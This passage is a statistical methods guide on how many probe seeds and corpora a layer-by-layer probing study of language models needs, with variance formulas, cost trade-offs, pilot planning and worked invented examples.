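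These calculations treat the corpus and the trained probes as fixed. To cover the other sources of variation, the researcher should repeat the whole selection for every combination of corpus and seed and publish each peak. In an invented example, three seeds give peaks at layers 12, 12 and 13 on corpus A, 13, 14 and 13 on corpus B, and 25, 25 and 24 on corpus C. The average is about layer 17, which was not the peak in any run. The full list shows that the seeds agree and that corpus C differs from the other two. A bootstrap over so few corpora is unreliable, since one in nine resamples would contain the same corpus three times. Kramár and colleagues had a related problem even with 100 seeds. The same seed kept scoring best in ordinary resamples, which made the intervals meaningless, so they added a little random variation to the resampled scores.

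The approximate depth of the peak layer may be stable even when the exact layer varies. Wu and Wei report that in all seven Qwen2.5 models, the best single layer for judging truth is 64% to 80% of the way through the model. With 100,000 labels, probes on that layer had an error 0.018 to 0.085 lower than probes on the last layer.

If a study needs a single layer, the researcher should choose it using data that are not used to compute the final score. To support a claim about new corpora, the researcher should choose the layer using all corpora but one, test it on the remaining one, and repeat until each corpus has been the test set. The report can then give the accuracy at the chosen layer alongside the full curve for each corpus.

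## How many seeds and how many corpora to use

Testing a chosen layer on each corpus in turn requires several corpora, and building a corpus usually takes far more work than training a probe. It is therefore worth calculating in advance how many corpora and probe seeds a claim requires.

### Why more seeds cannot replace corpora

Suppose a researcher builds n_C corpora independently, trains probes with n_S seeds on each, and averages the accuracy at one layer. The variance of that average is

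σ_C²/n_C + σ_S²/(n_C n_S)

Using more seeds reduces the seed term, σ_S²/(n_C n_S), but leaves the corpus term, σ_C²/n_C, exactly as it was.

In an invented example, the standard deviation is 0.05 over corpora and 0.01 over seeds.

| Corpora | Seeds per corpus | Probes trained | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.051 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.022 |
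| 7 | 1 | 7 | 0.019 |

With one corpus, going from one seed to 100 lowers the standard error by only 0.001. Going from one corpus to five, with one seed each, lowers it by more than half and takes 5 probes instead of 100. A standard error of 0.02 requires a variance of 0.0004. That takes 0.0026/0.0004 = 6.5 corpora with one seed each, or 0.0025/0.0004 = 6.25 with unlimited seeds, so the study needs seven corpora either way.

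If each corpus has its own test set, test-item noise adds σ_T²/n_C to the variance. With 200 independent test texts per corpus and an accuracy of 86%, σ_T² is about 0.0006, and the researcher needs eight corpora instead of seven. If all the probes share one such test set, its noise does not shrink as the number of corpora grows. That noise alone gives a standard error of about 0.025, so the total standard error cannot fall to 0.02 without more test texts.

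### When extra seeds are worth their cost

Let k_C be the time needed for one corpus, including writing the texts, checking the labels and running the model on them. Let k_S be the time needed for one more seed, which in a scan means fitting one probe at every layer. A study with n_C corpora and n_S seeds per corpus then takes n_C(k_C + n_S k_S).

Doubling the number of corpora halves the variance and doubles the cost, so the product of variance and cost depends only on the number of seeds per corpus:

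(σ_C² + σ_S²/n_S)(k_C + n_S k_S) = σ_C² k_C + σ_S² k_S + σ_C² k_S n_S + σ_S² k_C/n_S

As n_S grows, σ_C² k_S n_S rises and σ_S² k_C/n_S falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

n_S = √(σ_S² k_C / (σ_C² k_S))

In the example, σ_S²/σ_C² is 0.04. If a corpus takes as many resources as 400 fits, the best number of seeds is √(0.04 × 400) = 4. If it takes as many as 25 fits or fewer, one seed is best. For an unstable non-linear probe with the two standard deviations swapped, the ratio is 25, and the best number of seeds for a 400-fit corpus is √(25 × 400) = 100.

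The exact number of seeds rarely matters much. At the cost ratio of 400, reaching the same precision costs 2% more with one seed per corpus than with four, 1% more with ten, and 23% more with 100.

Medical researchers use the same formula to decide how many measurements to take from each patient. In an example from *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency*, each patient costs 60 units and each measurement costs 10. The study costs 12,180 units with one measurement per patient, 8,640 with three, and 8,400 with four. The formula gives an optimum of 3.74 measurements per patient. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* derives the same formula for therapy groups by minimising variance for a fixed budget.

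When a linear probe has a weight penalty and is trained to convergence, and the seed controls only training, σ_S is practically zero, and so is the number of seeds the formula gives. One seed is then enough for the estimate, though fitting the probe again with a second seed takes little compute and helps check that training converged.

### Planning with an uncertain standard deviation

These calculations treat σ_C and σ_S as known, but researchers have to estimate them, often from very few values. The table shows how uncertain such estimates are if the values are independent and normally distributed. Its last column gives the 95% interval for the mean.

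| Number of runs or corpora | 95% range for the true standard deviation | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 times the estimate | ± 9.0 times the estimate |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 times | ± 2.5 times |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 times | ± 1.2 times |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 times | ± 0.7 times |

Three seeds are too few to rank probes by stability. In the three-seed check by Lu and colleagues, the standard deviation was 4.3 points for Qwen3-0.6B Instruct and 1.2 points for Qwen3-14B Instruct. The true values could lie between about 2 and 27 points for the smaller model and between 0.6 and 7.6 points for the larger one. These ranges overlap, so the smaller model's probe may not be the less stable one. The standard deviations Lu and colleagues published are 18% lower than those given here because they divided by the number of seeds rather than by one less than that number. For Llama-3.2-1B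 Instruct, all three scores were identical, so the calculated range for the true value is zero to zero. This is clearly wrong and shows that the normal approximation fails with such a small test set.

*Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* (2025) compares results from three seeds with results from 100 in a study of bagging, a method that combines models trained on resampled data. In selected comparisons, the difference between two methods often changed sign among the three seeds. Even when all three gave the same sign, it did not always match the sign of the 100-seed average.

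The same ranges apply to corpora, but they affect the budget more. Suppose a pilot study gives a standard deviation of 0.05 over corpora, and the target is again a standard error of 0.02. If the pilot used three corpora, the full study could need anywhere from 2 to about 250. With five pilot corpora, the range is 3 to 52, and with ten it is 3 to 21.

The number of seeds is easier to plan than the number of corpora because a researcher can pool the variance between seeds across corpora. Three seeds on each of five corpora give ten degrees of freedom for estimating σ_S but only four for σ_C.

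A pilot should also use the same kind of test as the final claim. With the standard deviations Cho and colleagues found, reaching a standard error of 0.02 would take one seed within a domain but 100 seeds for transfer to another dataset in two of their models. Some of that variation comes from the data split.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, tested how well a pilot works for choosing the number of runs in a study. Using 1,000 copies of a small image classifier, each trained with a different seed, they simulated a researcher trying to show that two methods perform equally well. The researcher ran a pilot with five seeds per method, calculated the number of runs needed for an 80% chance of success, and then did the main study with new runs. The actual success rate was 66% for one definition of "equally well"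 and 60% for a stricter one. Two thirds of the pilots led to a study that was too small.

They then replaced the pilot's variance with its upper 80% confidence bound, which the true variance exceeds only 20% of the time if scores are normally distributed. The success rates rose to 80% and 78%. The true variance exceeded the bound more often than that for the classifier, because its accuracies had a long tail of low values, but planning with the bound still worked much better than planning with the pilot's variance.

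For corpora, the same correction means multiplying the pilot's standard deviation by about 2.1 if the pilot used three corpora, 1.6 if it used five and 1.3 if it used ten. A pilot estimate of 0.05 from five corpora becomes 0.078, and the number of corpora needed for a standard error of 0.02 rises from 7 to 16. The increase is large because five corpora give only a rough estimate of how much results vary between corpora.

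### The gap between two layers

Many claims about a probing map concern the gap between two layers, which varies only through the interactions of layers with corpora and seeds. The variance of the average gap is

2σ_LC²/n_C + 2σ_LS²/(n_C n_S)

The factor of 2 appears because each of the two layers has its own interaction effects, which the formula treats as independent.

In another invented case, a researcher expects layer 20 to beat layer 10 by 0.03. The standard deviations of the interactions are 0.02 for corpora and 0.005 for seeds. With one corpus and ten seeds, the standard error of the gap is

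√(0.0008 + 0.000005) = 0.028

which is almost as large as the gap. With ten corpora and two seeds on each, it is

√(0.00008 + 0.0000025) = 0.009

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends planning such paired comparisons from a pilot of about ten seeds. The researcher estimates the standard deviation s of the difference, decides on the smallest difference Δ that would matter, and calculates the sample size. For a claim about a property, corpora have to take the place of seeds. A standard approximation is

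n_C = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s/Δ)²

where 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5% and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With two seeds per corpus, s is √(0.0008 + 0.000025), or 0.029, and the result is 7.2, so eight corpora. The formula treats s as known, however. A t-test, which allows for the uncertainty in s, needs ten.

With few corpora, counting wins is a useful check because it does not assume a normal distribution. If two layers were equally good and never tied, one of them would win on every corpus 6% of the time with five corpora and 3% of the time with six.

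Showing that two layers are equally good takes more data than showing that one is better. A small study will rarely find a significant difference even when one exists, so a non-significant result doesn't show that the layers are equal. Knopov and Shvai recommend choosing a margin in advance and claiming equality only if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within it. In one of their examples, the standard deviation over runs was 0.008 AUROC and the margin was 0.01. If the methods were identical, two runs per method would have about a 3% chance of showing equality, and an 80% chance would require 12 runs per method. By the same reasoning, showing that layers 10 and 20 are equal to within 0.02 would take about 20 corpora in the example above.

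### Published guidance and what it rests on

The three main sources of guidance all deal with the same problem of choosing which factor to repeat, although none studied layer-by-layer scans.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, from May 2026, describes three seeds as the minimum for a variance decomposition and warns that the resulting shares of variance are imprecise. This advice comes from an experiment with four autoencoder variants, three training seeds for each, and nine checkpoints per run. Three is a sensible convention rather than a mathematical limit, since two seeds are enough to estimate the variance, though very poorly.

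The paper also estimates the effect of noise alone with 5,000 simulations in which the variants did not really differ. The variants' share of the variance exceeded 10% in about 2% of the simulations and exceeded 20% in fewer than 0.1%. Only 7 of the 34 benchmark scores had a share above 20%. Researchers can run the same simulation with their own number of corpora and seeds before interpreting the share of variance due to corpora.

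Another of the paper's calculations gives the smallest difference between two scores that would be significant at the 5% level. The threshold is 3.9s with one seed per score, where s is the standard deviation estimated from five runs. The paper's formula gives 2.3s for averages over three seeds and 1.5s for averages over five, but the values printed in the text beside it, 1.6s and 1.0s, are too low.

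Kishore's November 2026 tutorial adds a projection step, in which the researcher divides each estimated variance by the number of repetitions in a planned design and calculates the reliability that design would have. The table shows some projections for the tutorial's simulated ratings of students' texts.

| Prompt wordings × models × runs | Ratings per text | Projected generalizability coefficient |
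|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

Repeated runs help least because of the variances Kishore put into the simulation, so this result isn't evidence about real models. The method applies directly to probes. The invented map from earlier had a reliability of 0.50 with five seeds on one corpus. With one seed per corpus, its reliability is 0.83 for five corpora and 0.91 for ten.

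Kishore recommends six to ten prompt wordings for a more stable variance estimate. With four, the estimate was 0.053 and its 95% interval ran from 0.016 to 0.996. The recommendation is a rule of thumb, and even ten wordings leave the true standard deviation uncertain by a factor of nearly two.

The guidance with the most real data behind it is from September 2026. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed about 350,000 scores that language models acting as judges gave to other models' answers. Some judges consistently favour particular models. More questions cannot remove this error, because the same judge brings the same preference to every question. With a single judge, reliability therefore has a ceiling:

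variance between models / (variance between models + variance of the model-by-judge interaction)

On MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions, the ceiling was 0.798 for a panel of six current judges. One judge could not reach a reliability of 0.8 with any number of questions, but five judges could with 30.

A scan on one corpus has a similar ceiling, σ_L²/(σ_L² + σ_LC²), however many seeds it uses. In the example above, this ceiling is 0.50.

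Anand also found that changing the task raised the ceiling more than changing the number of judges. When the judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring one answer, the ceiling rose to 0.986, though this result comes from only 11 systems. But answers in the new task won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw them first. For probes, removing a surface cue from the corpora might likewise reduce σ_LC² with less work than building more corpora that still contain the cue.

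Anand searched for the best way to allocate a fixed number of judge calls and found that a single run per question and judge was best at every budget. With 120 calls on MT-Bench, for instance, the best design was 30 questions and four judges. This agrees with the formula for seeds, because a new judge or question takes no more calls than a repeated run, so repeating is never the better use of calls. A new corpus takes a lot of setup however many seeds are run on it, which is the only reason to use several seeds when seed variance is low.

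### Corpora from the same source count for less

All the formulas so far assume independent corpora. If one language model writes ten corpora from the same template, they share its style and its mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between the effects of any two of these corpora, the formula for test texts from one template also gives the effective number of corpora:

n_eff = n_C / (1 + (n_C − 1)ρ)

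With ten corpora and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent corpora is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. With a hundred corpora at the same correlation, it rises to 1.98, and it can't exceed 2 however many are added.

A researcher can't detect this from the scores on these corpora alone, because the shared error moves all the scores together and doesn't add to their spread. Suppose the standard deviation over all possible corpora is 0.05 and ρ is 0.5. A researcher who treats the ten corpora as independent will get a standard error of about 0.011, but the correct value is 0.037.

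Using more sources is a better solution than writing more corpora with the same one. If five generators write two corpora each, and only corpora from the same generator are correlated, the ten corpora are worth 6.7 independent ones and the standard error is 0.019. This design also makes it possible to estimate ρ, using a mixed-effects model with a random effect for the generator:

accuracy ~ 1 + (1 | generator) + (1 | generator:corpus)

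The correlation ρ is the generator variance divided by the sum of the generator variance and the variance among corpora from the same generator. A study with only one generator cannot estimate ρ.

The shared feature could also be an instruction. For the deception probes of Natarajan and colleagues, the instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance and the fact dataset for 2.5%. Suppose a researcher built ten corpora with different facts but the same instruction pair. If these two factors were the only sources of corpus variance, the correlation between the corpora would be 70.6/73.1, or 0.97, and the ten would provide as much information as 1.03 independent corpora. The real number would be somewhat different, since the published analysis doesn't separate interactions from the remaining variance and the instructions varied widely. Still, a pilot for a deception probe should vary the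 instructions before the facts.

Anand's judges give a rough idea of which sources are independent. Open models from different families disagreed 2.2 times as much as models from the same family. When the same model ran through two providers, its judgments disagreed at most 5% as much as those of different models. Two versions of one generator are therefore probably a poor substitute for generators from different developers, although nobody has measured this for probing corpora.

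### A procedure for planning a scan

1. Run a pilot. Write down the claim, the smallest difference that matters and the rule that decides which corpora represent the property. Then build about five corpora that differ in topic, template and generator, and train probes with three seeds on each. Keep the layer range, token position and metric the same as in the planned study.

2. Estimate the seed, corpus and interaction variances, and subtract test-item noise where necessary. Replace the corpus variance and the layer-by-corpus variance with their upper 80% bounds.

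3. Project the standard error for several designs. If the seed term is already small, compare designs that differ only in the number of corpora. Reduce that number to its effective value wherever corpora share a source. If no affordable design is precise enough, narrow the claim to the named corpora or accept a larger margin.

4. Fix the design before the main scan, including how to choose the layer and what to do with failed training runs. Knopov and Shvai advise leaving the pilot runs out of the final test, because the pilot's results determined the size of the study. Discarding seeds costs little, but discarding corpora is expensive. A researcher who keeps the pilot corpora should report this and show the result without them.

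5. Report the score for every combination of corpus, seed and layer, what the seed controlled, and each variance with its interval. Say whether the corpora are fixed or a sample from a larger population. This makes a difference even to a simple average. Gao and colleagues, for example, average six datasets within each seed and then give the standard deviation over five seeds. That figure describes how reproducible the average is on those six datasets, and contains no uncertainty about a seventh.

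The number of seeds and corpora depends on what the study is for.

| Purpose | Corpora | Seeds per corpus | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 1 or 2 | 2, to check the training code | Every curve, without a claim about the property |
| Claim about one corpus | 1, with a large independent test set | 2 if the linear probe has converged, otherwise 5 to 10 | An interval covering seeds and test items, and the name of the corpus |
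| Claim about a property | At least 5 from different sources, often 10 or more after the pilot | 1 to 4, from the cost formula | An interval based on the number of corpora, and each corpus's own map |
| Choosing a probe to deploy | Several for training and at least 3 others for testing, including realistic traffic | 1 if the linear probe has converged, otherwise about 20 | The selected probe's score on each test corpus, including the worst |

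For deployment, a study needs enough seeds that at least one is likely to be among the best tenth. The chance of this with n seeds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% for ten seeds and 88% for twenty. With the 100 seeds per architecture in the Gemini study, a good candidate almost certainly exists, but finding it still requires validation data. After about twenty seeds, improving the validation set therefore probably helps more than adding seeds.

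The counts in the table, the five-corpus pilot and the three-seed minimum are rules of thumb. The 5% significance level, the 80% chance of detection and the 80% variance bound are conventions. The variance, cost and effective-number formulas follow from the model, so their results are only as accurate as the variances, costs and correlations a researcher puts into them.
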